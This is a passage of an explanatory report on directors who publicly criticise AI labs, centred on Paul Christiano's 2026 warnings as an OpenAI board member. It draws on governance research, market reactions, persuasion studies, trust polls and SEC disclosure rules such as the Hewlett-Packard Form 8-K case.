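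Finally, she can take her evidence to a regulator before going to the public. Blue Avocado treats the state attorney general as a last resort for directors who suspect a crime, after they have written to the rest of the board and the auditor. The OpenAI Foundation's directors could reasonably take this step sooner, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware already supervise the nonprofit. But her colleagues may stop trusting her if they find out, and an investigation can take months, which is a long time if Christiano is right about how fast AI is advancing. A regulator also needs a law to enforce, and his complaint about poorly protected algorithms does not obviously describe anything illegal.

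## How do investors, staff and regulators react?

When a director of a listed company resigns over a dispute and the news gets out, the share price falls by a few per cent on average, and the company often replaces some of its managers within a year. These patterns come from studies of many companies, so they are a better guide than individual cases such as Ross Perot's or Roy Disney's. There is much less evidence from AI labs. In 2023 OpenAI's staff, investors and regulators reacted strongly to Sam Altman's dismissal, but hardly anyone outside the company reacted to the paper by Helen Toner that had annoyed him.

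### Share prices after a public dispute

Researchers measure investors' reactions by the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that the overall market's movement does not explain. If a share falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is about −2%.

Agrawal and Chen's *Boardroom brawls* (2017) examines disputes that ended with at least one director leaving. The two professors started from about 1,100 resignation letters that American companies disclosed between 1994 and 2006, according to Gerdes's *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article about a draft of the study. They identified 181 cases in which the director left because of a dispute.

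Share prices fell significantly on news that a director had left over a dispute. They fell further when the director was a company insider, or when the dispute was about strategy, financing, or managers putting their own interests ahead of the shareholders'. Most of the companies were already doing badly, and they were more likely than others to lose their stock-exchange listing in the following year. Directors were more likely to be involved in a dispute if they were newer to the board, or if they were entrepreneurs, venture capitalists or investment bankers.

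The sample is biased towards directors who wanted a public fight, because until August 2004 a company had to disclose a dispute only if the departing director described it in a letter and asked for it to be made public. The sample also leaves out anyone who criticised the company and stayed on the board, as Paul Christiano has done.

*Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) used a smaller sample but compared different kinds of departure. Dewally and Peck searched the Wall Street Journal and a news database for outside directors who resigned between 1990 and 2003, and ended up with 52 announcements at 49 companies. In half of them, the directors said they were too busy or gave personal reasons, and the other half were "conflict" resignations. They then randomly picked 52 companies where an outside director had left without an announcement in the financial press.

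| | Conflict (26) | Busy (26) | Quiet (52) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal return, one day | −1.17% | Slight rise | No announcement |
| Abnormal return, three days | −3.10% | Slight rise | No announcement |
| Return above the market, next six months | +27.9% | −4.4% | −5.0% |
| Return above the market, next twelve months | +3.6% | −8.4% | −4.1% |
| Changed top managers in the next year | 58% | 33% | 4% |
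| Adopted takeover defences in the next year | 35% | 8% | 6% |

The two short-term falls are the only returns that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a result that large less than one time in 20.

Some of these resignations only loosely count as conflicts. Judging by the percentages Dewally and Peck report, about 12 of the 26 announcements cited uncooperative management and about seven gave no reason. The rest cited an investigation, poor results or a reduced shareholding. Dewally and Peck counted the unexplained resignations as conflicts partly because investors had reacted badly to them, with an average abnormal return of −1% over two days. But the median was close to zero, so a few large falls must account for most of that average.

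These companies were also mostly small. Half of those with a conflict resignation had total assets of about $80 million or less, roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic raised in its share offering. One director's view may be the best information investors can get about a small company with poor accounts, but at a large AI company they have product launches, revenue figures and dozens of analysts to go on.

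### Did the criticism cause the fall?

When a company's shares fall after a director criticizes it, the cause may be the problem being criticized rather than the criticism. Suppose a director resigns and says the company has overstated its profits, and the shares drop by 10%. If she is right, they would have dropped anyway once the company corrected its accounts. She made the loss happen sooner, and perhaps made it smaller by stopping the problem earlier.

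*Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) tested a closely related question with American data from 1999 to 2010. It examined independent directors who left unexpectedly, whether or not they said anything. An earlier version covered 10,513 companies and 64,105 outside directors between 1989 and 2004, according to Business Ethics' *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (2010).

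Fahlenbrach and colleagues report that shares fell when companies announced a director's surprise departure. Afterwards, these companies had worse share-price and operating performance, made worse acquisitions, and were more likely to restate their earnings or face a shareholder lawsuit.

A company may do badly after a director leaves because it lost a good monitor, or because the director saw trouble coming and got out. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, a summary for investment professionals by Gocek (2017), describes a test based on departures caused by directors' deaths, which are unrelated to what anyone knew about the company's future. If losing a director did the damage, trouble should have followed those departures too. The results fitted the second explanation better, and Gocek reads them as showing that directors leave because they anticipate bad events,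 and that their leaving does not cause those events.

This suggests that silence would not have protected most of these companies for long. It also makes departures without a public explanation worth noticing, since investors lose out when a director who knows of a problem leaves without disclosing it. But the study does not isolate the effect of criticism, because most of the directors in it presumably left without criticising anybody.

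Research from China comes closer to separating how investors react to the director from how they react to the criticism. Independent directors there publish opinions on major board decisions. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?*, found that when a director publicly opposed a decision, the company's shares fell, but shares in other companies where the same director held a seat rose.

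The rise at the other companies suggests that investors were glad to have a director there who would object, and that the fall at the first company was mostly a reaction to what she had objected to. If investors simply disliked outspoken directors, both prices should have fallen. Investors in the United States may react differently, but this is the most direct evidence that share prices can fall after criticism even when investors approve of the critic.

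### Changes at the company

In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck found that companies where directors left in conflict were far more likely to change their chief executive or other top managers, even after accounting for company size, board and earlier performance. They concluded that public criticism pushes the remaining directors to act.

They also caution that a director may resign because she already expects the management to change, or that she may have been blocking the change. Poor performance is a third possible explanation. These companies' shares had lagged the market by about 18% on average in the six months before the resignation, and boards often dismiss executives after a run like that, whether or not a director resigns.

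The shares' recovery over the next six months is even less reliable as evidence that criticism helps. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and it had almost vanished after a year. Dewally and Peck acknowledge that it could reflect the tendency of shares that have fallen a long way to recover some of the loss. Seven of the companies also left the stock exchange before the six months were up, including two that went bankrupt and two that other companies bought. To keep these seven in the sample, Dewally and Peck assumed that their shares matched the market in the months with no price, which overstates the returns of a bankrupt company.

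About a third of the companies with a conflict resignation adopted a takeover defence afterwards, as Papa John's did against John Schnatter. However, the link between these resignations and takeover defences disappeared once other differences between companies were taken into account.

Weaker boards were more likely to lose a director this way. The chief executive also chaired the board in 62% of the conflict cases, compared with 40% of the cases where directors left quietly, and the boards in conflict cases were smaller and had fewer outsiders. The critics seldom left alone. On average, about two-fifths of a company's outside directors resigned together, which makes a personality clash a less likely explanation. Such resignations were rare, since announced resignations of any kind never made up more than about 8% of outside directors' departures in a year, and only about half of those resignations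 involved a conflict.

### Do dissenters lose their careers?

Directors who expect to lose future board seats if they criticize a company have a reason to keep quiet. Dewally and Peck think that concern for reputation can also lead directors to speak out. Their conflict directors were typically in their mid-fifties, still working, and often finance professionals on the audit or pay committee. If the accounts turned out to be false, people would ask what these directors had been doing, so a public exit protected their reputations.

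American boards do not publish how each member voted, so it is hard to follow the careers of directors who object and stay. But Chinese listed companies must disclose independent directors' votes. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) used these records to compare directors on the same board, covering 859 proposals that drew dissent between 2004 and 2012. Because the directors were voting on the same proposal at the same company, a difference between them could not come from one having joined a worse company.

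Jiang and colleagues found that directors with more at stake in their careers, judging by their age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. The dissenters later gained more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of penalties from regulators. The researchers also found that dissent improved companies mainly because shareholders, creditors and regulators acted on the information it gave them.

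Du and colleagues, also studying China, found nearly the opposite about careers. Directors who dissented tended to lose more directorships, even though investors seemed to value them. They suggest that companies may prefer lax directors because managers find them easier to control. The two findings are hard to reconcile. The studies measure dissent differently, and a director who objects at a troubled company may lose seats because of the company's troubles. Together, they don't establish whether a prospective critic should expect to gain or lose directorships.

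Regulators can also affect whether directors object. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, another study of Chinese boards, found that independent directors voted against management more often after a director they were connected to received a penalty for negligence, and that the effect lasted a long time. American regulators seldom penalise outside directors personally, so members of an AI lab's board have less of this incentive to object.

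These findings may matter less to safety critics, because many of them do not make a living from board seats. After leaving OpenAI's board, Toner kept working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and became its interim executive director in 2025. Christiano came to the board from a research career. If he lost the seat, other labs might hesitate to appoint him, but he would have no obvious difficulty finding work.

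### Microsoft's shares in November 2023

OpenAI was not publicly traded when its directors dismissed Altman, so the closest measure of investors' reaction is the share price of Microsoft, its largest investor. OpenAI announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November, about half an hour before the American stock market closed. Microsoft's abnormal return is the percentage change in its share price minus the percentage change in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

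| | Thursday 16 | Friday 17 | Monday 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, closing price | $376.17 | $369.85 | $377.44 |
| Microsoft, change | | −1.68% | +2.05% |
| S&P 500, close | 4,508.24 | 4,514.02 | 4,547.38 |
| S&P 500, change | | +0.13% | +0.74% |
| Microsoft, abnormal return | | −1.81% | +1.31% |

Microsoft's stock fell 1.68% on Friday while the market rose 0.13%, an abnormal return of −1.81%. Microsoft had about 7.4 billion shares, so this was a loss of roughly $50 billion relative to the market. The stock recovered most of that loss on Monday, after Microsoft announced overnight that it was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman. Over the two days, the abnormal return was about −0.5%.

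Even Friday's figure is weak evidence of alarm. In that period Microsoft's daily return often differed from the index's by about a percentage point without any particular news, and the daily figure also includes anything that moved the shares before the announcement. The loss also seems too large to reflect only Microsoft's claim on part of OpenAI's profits, since OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the whole company at around $86 billion. Either investors feared for the Microsoft products that relied on OpenAI's models, or some of the fall was chance. Researchers average over many events to reduce the effect of chance.

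The calculation measures the reaction to Altman's dismissal, not to Toner's paper. The paper had been public since October, and the announcement did not mention it. The New York Times reported the quarrel over it on 21 November, after both trading days. An investor who sold on Friday afternoon was reacting to the sudden loss of a chief executive and to the board's statement that he had not been candid.

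Measuring from the paper's publication would not work much better. It was a long policy paper with a few pages on OpenAI, and probably few Microsoft shareholders read it. Microsoft also reported its quarterly results that month, which would have moved the price far more. Toner's criticism most likely had no effect on Microsoft's shares, but the price data cannot prove this.

### Staff and investors at OpenAI

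The employees' letter was the strongest response to the dismissal. About 500 employees had signed it by the morning of Monday 20 November, and more than 700 of roughly 770 eventually did. The signatories accused the directors of lacking competence, judgement and care for the company's mission and its employees. They said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

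When so many people sign a letter, they usually have more than one motive. Many employees admired Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing to change their minds. They also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at nearly three times what it had been worth to investors at the start of the year. The sale was in doubt with Altman gone and the staff threatening to follow, but it went ahead after he returned. So the letter shows that the directors had lost the staff's support, but it is poor evidence of how the staff judged the directors' complaints, most of which they had not yet heard.

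OpenAI's outside investors were angry too, and some considered suing the directors. They had little power to act, because they had no seats on the board and no vote on its members. OpenAI had warned them in writing to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and was in the same legal position. But it could offer jobs to the people who made OpenAI valuable, and it promised to match their pay.

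Investors did not seem to hold the former directors' later accusations against Altman. In May 2024, Toner and Tasha McCauley publicly accused him of fostering a culture of lying. That October, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, almost twice its valuation the year before. The new investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. Toner thought the board had been unable to control the chief executive, but the investors had apparently concluded from his dismissal that a nonprofit board should have less power over the business.

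Roy Disney and Stanley Gold complained about losses that Disney's shareholders had already suffered, and the shareholders withheld their votes. Toner and McCauley, by contrast, said that the chief executive was untrustworthy while the company's value was rising quickly, so an investor could believe them and still buy the shares.

### Regulators and legislators

Altman complained that Toner's paper was dangerous because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating OpenAI. There is no public sign that the agency ever used the paper, and it could have read the same information in the press.

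The board's own announcement had more effect. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The agency had sought records from the company after the directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. A chief executive who misleads his board may also have misled investors, which can be illegal even at a private company. The inquiry does not appear to have led to any charges.

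Competition authorities focused more on Microsoft. In December 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, and referred to the recent upheaval in OpenAI's governance. It decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. The European Commission had also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. Shortly after that, in July 2024, Microsoft gave up the right to send an observer to OpenAI's board.

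These authorities investigated possible deception of investors and a possible merger because their laws cover both. They were not responding to what Toner had written about OpenAI's safety. No American regulator in 2023 was responsible for deciding whether a company had released a chatbot too early.

Legislators can take up a complaint that no existing law covers. On 17 September 2024, Toner testified alongside a former OpenAI researcher at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on what insiders thought of AI. She told the senators that the public had not grasped how seriously companies such as OpenAI took the goal of building machines as capable as people. Her time on the board was an obvious reason to invite her. The hearing did not produce a law, and any later bill would be hard to trace to her testimony because many researchers and former employees were telling Congress similar things.

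The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the most power over OpenAI, and they used it in the agreements that accompanied the 2025 restructuring. They were responding mainly to OpenAI's plan to change its legal form. Toner's criticism in 2023 may have made them more attentive to the board's independence, but nobody has shown that it did.

### Reactions to Christiano

No investor, legislator or attorney general appears to have responded publicly to Christiano's warnings in the autumn of 2026. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about its models' security risks around the end of September, roughly three weeks after his first statement. No public evidence connects the subpoena to his warnings, and the break-in at Hugging Face was sufficient reason to issue it.

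Officials may have had nothing to act on. In September Christiano described a danger from the whole industry and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. His remarks in November about intruders in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems were more specific, and a regulator could ask both companies for their security records. That request might well stay confidential for months.

Investors had a chance to react to Christiano's criticism when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Three days earlier, on a podcast, he had criticised the company's security and called for a halt to research its future models depended on. The shares still rose 17% on their first day.

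There is no earlier market price from which to calculate an abnormal return, but any effect of his remarks was too small to see. One reason may be that his warning includes a forecast many investors would like, that superintelligence could be very near. An investor who cares mainly about profits could take that as a reason to buy, particularly if she thinks a pause is unlikely. Perot's claim that General Motors was wasting billions gave investors no such reason.

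The journalist Wilkins gave the most openly hostile response, comparing Christiano to a version of the engineer in *Terminator 2* who learns that his work will destroy humanity and continues it anyway.

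## Does criticism from a board member make a lab more or less trusted?

Paul Christiano's warnings had no visible effect on investors, but they may have changed what other people think of OpenAI. Experiments since the 1960s suggest that people find a speaker more convincing when she argues against her own interests. A director who calls her lab unsafe should therefore lower listeners' confidence in its safety more than an outsider who says the same thing. She might also raise their confidence in its board, because a lab that tolerates criticism seems to have less to hide. Nobody appears to have measured either effect at an AI lab, and the best evidence is about other speakers, mostly politicians.

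### Why people believe a speaker with something to lose

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments about the justice system attributed to either a criminal or a prosecutor. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, the criminal convinced hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement.

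*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment that Wood ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken to find out why this happens. Participants read about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. Major changes could put the company in financial trouble, while gradual ones could permanently pollute the river. In every version, a lawyer running for mayor gave a speech taking the environmental side. Some participants learned that he had a background with environmental interests, and others that his background was with industry. He spoke either to the company's workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

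The lawyer was less persuasive when participants could explain his speech by something other than the facts. If he had an environmentalist background, they thought he was sincere but probably had a distorted view of the issue, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was speaking to environmentalists, they suspected he was telling the audience what it wanted to hear and thought him less sincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias. He was more persuasive when his background or audience gave him a reason to say the opposite, because the most likely remaining explanation was that the river was in danger. Petty, Fleming and colleagues report that research has consistently found the same effect.

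A chief executive who praises his own lab can be suspected of both reporting bias and knowledge bias. A director who criticises it is largely free of reporting bias, since the people who control her seat would usually prefer her to keep quiet, but she may still have a knowledge bias. Hardly anyone would think that Christiano warns about AI to please OpenAI, but he has spent most of his career on the dangers of AI, so a sceptic can believe he is sincere and still think he exaggerates.

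The closest parallel to a director who criticises her lab is a politician who criticises her own party. The political scientists Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling tested the effect of such criticism on 1,610 students in 2006 and 2007. Each student watched a news video about domestic spying and read a report on the Iraq war, in which members of Congress either praised or criticised President George W. Bush. The researchers varied whether these politicians were Republicans, like Bush, or Democrats, and whether the news seemed to come from CNN or Fox. The students then rated Bush's handling of national security.

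Students who supported neither party responded only to politicians who spoke against their own side's interests. They were about 14 percentage points more likely to disapprove of Bush after hearing Republicans criticise him than after hearing Democrats praise him. The difference between hearing Democrats criticise him and hearing Republicans praise him was small and not statistically significant. Republican students were about 12 points more likely to disapprove after criticism from Republicans than after criticism from Democrats, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. The critics' party made little difference to Democratic students. Only about a tenth of them approved of Bush's record on security, so criticism from either party had little room to lower their approval.

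The researchers built the videos from real footage, so the videos differed in more than the speaker's party, and some of the effect may come from what the politicians said. A later experiment with more than 12,800 participants avoided this problem by comparing speeches on immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump with an actor's recordings of the same speeches. The leader's identity added to the effect of the words only when he told members of his own party something unexpected. That could mean supporters follow their leader to a new position without reasoning that he must have had good evidence for it.

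If the same holds for AI, a director's criticism should have the most effect on people who like the lab, such as its employees and loyal customers. Somebody who already considers OpenAI reckless has little confidence to lose. A message may also be too alarming to persuade. Wood suggested that listeners who hear a position very far from their own may refuse to believe that the facts led the speaker to it, and look for another explanation. Christiano's claim that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in a lecture hall is probably that far from what many listeners believe.

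### What makes a signal costly

"Decoding Intentions", the paper that lost Helen Toner Sam Altman's goodwill, approaches the same question through the theory of costly signals. It starts from a problem also set out in the political science paper "Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms": people with an obvious reason to misrepresent what they privately know cannot credibly reveal it. A lab has this problem when it calls its models safe, because it would say so whether or not they were. It becomes more believable if it does something that a careless lab would find too costly.

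The paper from CSET distinguishes four mechanisms by when the sender pays. The examples for directors in the last column are hypothetical.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example for AI | What a director could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only on breaking the commitment | A public commitment to test models | Promise in public to resign if the lab skips a test |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities | Give up valuable shares before speaking |
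| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips | Agree to answer a regulator's questions every year |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but partly recoverable | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Put her pay in escrow until auditors approve the lab's safeguards |

Sacrifices like the shares Jacob Coxon gave up when he left Anthropic are better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. They would show that a claim is true only if critics lost more by making false claims than true ones. A director who says that intruders reached her lab's code meets this condition fairly well, because the lab could embarrass her with the facts if it hadn't happened. A claim that the industry is on a dangerous path would be harder to disprove.

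For public criticism to show how strong a board member's concerns are, the member must also expect to suffer for voicing them. Toner lost her seat within weeks of publishing her paper, but she had not expected many people to read it and seems not to have foreseen the consequences. Her willingness to publish is therefore weaker evidence of strong concerns than it would be if she had expected to lose her seat.

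Labs have reason to want believable signals about each other's safety practices. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues that companies and militaries will cut more corners on safety if they cannot tell whether their competitors are being careful, because each will fear that the others are taking advantage of it. An outspoken director could help competitors judge this. Anthropic has little reason to believe OpenAI's press releases about safety, but it might believe an OpenAI director who had criticised the company before and now said that a specific problem was fixed.

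### How much should a listener change her mind?

The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a director would criticise the lab if it had a serious safety fault, divided by the chance that she would if it had none.

In a hypothetical case, a listener thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a lab has a serious fault. Two of its directors then make identical statements that its safety is inadequate. One joined the board with no known opinion and reached this view after reading the board's papers. The other was already famous for holding this view when the lab appointed him.

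| | Persuaded by inside evidence | Known critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of criticising if there is a fault | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of criticising if there is no fault | 3% | 75% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1.2 |
| Listener's estimate after criticism | 71% | 23% |
| Listener's estimate after silence | 15% | 9% |

To update, the listener multiplies her starting odds by the ratio. For the first director, her odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, or about 71%. For the known critic, they become 1.2 to 4, or about 23%, barely above the 20% she started with.

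A board member known for criticising AI labs may well understand AI better than his colleague does. But listeners who know his views have already taken his expertise into account, so they learn almost nothing new about this lab when he repeats those views. They would learn more from his silence. If he criticises everybody else but has nothing bad to say about a lab he can see from the inside, that is mildly reassuring, provided he is free to speak.

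Christiano's statement of September 2026 belongs in the second column. He published it on the day OpenAI announced his appointment, so it can hardly reflect what he learned as a director. People who had followed his work should have changed their minds very little. Those who had never heard of him learned that a leading expert was worried, which would have been just as important if he had stayed in government.

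His November remarks about specific break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic deserve more weight, because even a habitual pessimist would be less likely to make them if both companies' systems were secure. They would deserve even more weight if he had learned of the break-ins from board papers.

Toner and Tasha McCauley's 2024 accusations against Altman are closer to the first column, because they rested on years of dealing with him as directors. But by then Toner and McCauley were also defending their decision to dismiss him, which they would have wanted to justify even if it had been a mistake. That makes their ratio lower than 10, though probably still well above that of a critic who had made up his mind before joining the board.

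### Why would a lab appoint a critic?

OpenAI says it appointed Christiano because it wants people who will challenge it. Bret Taylor, who praised Christiano when he joined, has a stake in how the appointment looks because he chairs OpenAI's boards and runs Sierra, a software company and OpenAI business partner.

*OpenAI Report Card* is much less charitable. It calls the appointment "the bare minimum" that OpenAI's agreement with California required and says it looks more like a public relations move than good governance. The timing gives this reading some support, since OpenAI named Christiano shortly before the agreement's deadline and seven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face made headlines. The report also lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years, including the Preparedness team, which it says OpenAI closed right before the break-in.

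The report's anonymous authors also have a stake. In May 2026 they wrote to California's attorney general to complain that OpenAI's board structure lacked safeguards for independent oversight. That makes them known critics in the sense of the example above, and few readers will have expected them to praise the appointment. But their facts about the deadline are easy to check and do not depend on their motives.

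But the deadline explains only why OpenAI had to appoint somebody, not why it chose Christiano. OpenAI could have met the requirement with another banker, but it chose a man who said on his first day that the company was not on track. That was at least slightly damaging, and a company interested only in good publicity could have found someone more discreet. Public relations may have been one motive among several, but his vote counts the same whatever the motive was.

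The dissolved safety teams are the better argument against OpenAI. "Decoding Intentions" warns that an organisation sending several signals at once may send contradictory ones. Appointing a safety expert to a part-time board while closing teams of full-time safety staff seems a good example. Running those teams costs more than giving one person a seat, so the closures are probably the more informative signal, unless OpenAI moved the same work elsewhere in the company.

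Readers on LessWrong, where Christiano posted his statement, argued about whether he could achieve anything. One was impressed that the Safety and Security Committee can delay releases, an unusual power for a board, but pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and running them internally. Another doubted that the company would obey its own governance rules. A third asked Christiano what would get done now that he had joined that hadn't been done before. That question is the right test of whether he is a useful check, but outsiders can't answer it while the committee publishes so little. Not For Private Gain reported early warning signs that the nonprofit was not supervising the company as closely as the restructuring agreements intended.

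The harshest response came from a reader who had also once been affiliated with OpenAI. This commenter argued that AI companies had "captured" much of the AI safety community, and that by joining the board Christiano was in effect committing himself not to discuss those companies honestly. The commenter resigned from Constellation, an AI safety research centre where Christiano's ideas are influential, to break with that approach. The commenter also wrote that ties to OpenAI had led researchers, "including both Paul and myself", to behave with low integrity. The commenter deserves some extra credence for this admission, because it too goes against the speaker's own interests.

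Others defended a division of labour in which some thoughtful people join powerful institutions and give up their public voice, while the rest stay independent and speak freely. One reader replied that it was crazy for the world to make people choose. Another thought that technical work for OpenAI was unethical but that a board seat was defensible, and trusted Christiano to leave and say why if he changed his mind.

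This argument came before Christiano's November interviews, which count against the prediction that he would go quiet. But he has been much less open about OpenAI's managers, so the commenter may still prove partly right.

The appointment also changes how listeners should treat Christiano's words. In Baum and Groeling's experiment, the persuasive messages were praise from opponents and criticism from allies. Before September, Christiano's praise of OpenAI was closer to praise from an outsider. Now he shares responsibility for the company's safety, so his praise is partly for his own work. But his criticism has become more credible, because he has a seat and colleagues' goodwill to lose. If OpenAI hoped that a respected critic would vouch for it, appointing him made his endorsement less valuable.

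### What silence tells outsiders

Most directors of AI labs never criticise their lab in public. Outsiders can't tell whether these directors are satisfied or raise their complaints only in meetings.

In the worked example, the known critic was free to speak, and his silence cut the listener's estimate of the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 9%. If half of all such critics would keep quiet whatever they saw, out of courtesy to colleagues or because of a promise, his silence would lower the estimate only to 18%. A lab that discourages criticism therefore loses most of the reassurance that its directors' silence could provide.

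A board member's restraint can also spread to people outside the board. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of the movement's members worry about AI. After Altman's dismissal in November 2023, a commenter in the *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread* on the effective altruism forum complained that the movement had given Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, and had then generally refrained from criticising OpenAI. The commenter also cited Toner's apology for even mild criticism in an academic paper as an example of this restraint.

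A LessWrong commenter similarly argued that the grant had given OpenAI moral legitimacy. In the commenter's view, many people in the movement privately thought badly of the company but said little publicly, and some went to work there. This was a guess about other people's reasons, and some may simply have liked OpenAI. But if the guess is right, giving one critic a board seat can quieten many others who have no seat and no duty to the company.

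Karnofsky's influence on the board is just as hard to judge. When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what his seat had achieved, one person replied that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The same person added that, on any board, it is hard to know what would have happened without a particular director. The same problem applies to judging whether Christiano has made OpenAI safer.

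### Surveys of public trust

Americans had a low opinion of AI companies before Christiano joined OpenAI's board. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (June 2026) found that Americans were sceptical of the companies even though more of them were using chatbots, including for information about their health. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (August 2026) reported that people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself.

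Polls from that autumn also found widespread concern about AI. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a Time opinion article, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) wrote that most voters do not trust the heads of AI companies to act in society's best interests.

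None of these surveys isolates the effect of a director's criticism. The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC results came out a few weeks after Christiano's first statement, but people had also just heard about the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, and most had probably never heard of him. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) appeared on 13 November, between Christiano's lecture in Toronto and his podcast interview. Respondents rated the leaders of all the major companies together, so the survey could not have shown a change in trust specific to OpenAI.

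The polls suggest that the general public has little trust in AI labs for a director's criticism to reduce, much as Democrats in 2006 had little approval of Bush left to withdraw. The overwhelming support for independent standards suggests that most people would not accept a critic on the board as a substitute for outside checks.

Researchers could run a proper test cheaply by showing several thousand people the same warning about a lab's security and randomly attributing it to a current director, a former director, a competitor or a professor. They could then ask people how safe they thought the lab was and, separately, how much they trusted its board. Telling half of those who saw the current director's warning that she had kept her seat would show whether a lab gains trust by tolerating her criticism.

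## What must be disclosed when a director disagrees, and what is proposed for AI labs?

Disclosure rules can make a director's silence easier to interpret by requiring the company to report disagreements. In the United States, a listed company must report a disagreement that leads a director to resign, but not one with a director who stays. OpenAI is private, so it doesn't have to report either. Most current proposals for AI labs concern safety tests, incidents and outside evaluators, and very few deal with directors who disagree.

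### What a listed company must file

Form 8-K is the report that a listed company files with the SEC when something important happens between its regular financial reports. Anyone can read it online. Item 5.02 of the form covers the departure of directors. Suppose a director of Anthropic resigned because she thought the company had released a model too early:

1. The clock would start when she told Anthropic of her decision, even if she planned to stay until the end of the month. The company would have four business days to file.
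2. Because she disagreed with its "operations, policies, or practices", Anthropic would have to describe the disagreement briefly, and give the date and her committee posts.
3. If she had written to the company about her reasons, it would have to attach the letter, whether or not she asked it to.
4. Anthropic would have to give her a copy of the filing no later than the day it filed. She could reply in a letter, which the company would have to file within two business days of receiving it.

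It is not always clear when the deadline for reporting a director's resignation starts to run. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, describes an exchange in which SEC staff questioned whether a company had reported a resignation on time. A company that misses the deadline can lose, for a year, the use of a short form for selling new shares.

Many disagreements fall outside the rule altogether.

| What happens | Must the company report the disagreement? |
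| --- | --- |
| A director resigns, or refuses to stand again, over a disagreement that an executive knows about | Yes |
| Her electors remove her for cause | Yes |
| Her electors remove her without cause | No, only the fact and the date |
| The board leaves her off its list of candidates | No |
| She complains only to other outside directors, then resigns for "personal reasons" | No |
| She votes against a decision and stays | No |

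The third row matters most to a director who criticizes her AI lab. Delaware law generally lets those who elect a director remove her without cause. They could therefore remove her for speaking out, and the company would report only her departure.

### Tom Perkins and Hewlett-Packard

The best-known test of Item 5.02 began after a Hewlett-Packard (HP) director talked to the press. In January 2006 HP started looking for the source of leaks about its board meetings. Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist who chaired the board's nominating and governance committee, believed he and the company's chairman had agreed to handle the matter privately. Under that plan, they would get the leaker to promise not to do it again, then tell the other directors, without naming anyone, that the problem was solved.

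The chairman instead took the findings to the full board on 18 May. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007) describes about 90 minutes of heated discussion, after which the directors voted by secret ballot to ask the leaker to resign. Perkins, who thought the offence was minor, objected again, resigned and walked out, while the leaker refused to resign.

HP filed its Form 8-K on 22 May, two days before the deadline, and reported only that Perkins had left. On its lawyers' advice, the company had concluded that he disagreed with the chairman and not with HP. The SEC rejected that distinction. Perkins had objected to how HP handled sensitive information and to a decision the board had made by majority vote, and both were matters of company policy.

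HP did not disclose the reasons for Perkins's resignation until 6 September, after he and SEC staff had begun to question the filing. By then the resignation was only a small part of the story, because HP's investigators had obtained the phone records of directors and journalists by impersonating them.

Hewlett-Packard settled the SEC's claim in May 2007. According to the Associated Press' *Hewlett-Packard settles SEC claim over director’s resignation tied to spying scandal* (2007), the company paid no fine, admitted no guilt, and agreed only not to break the reporting rules again.

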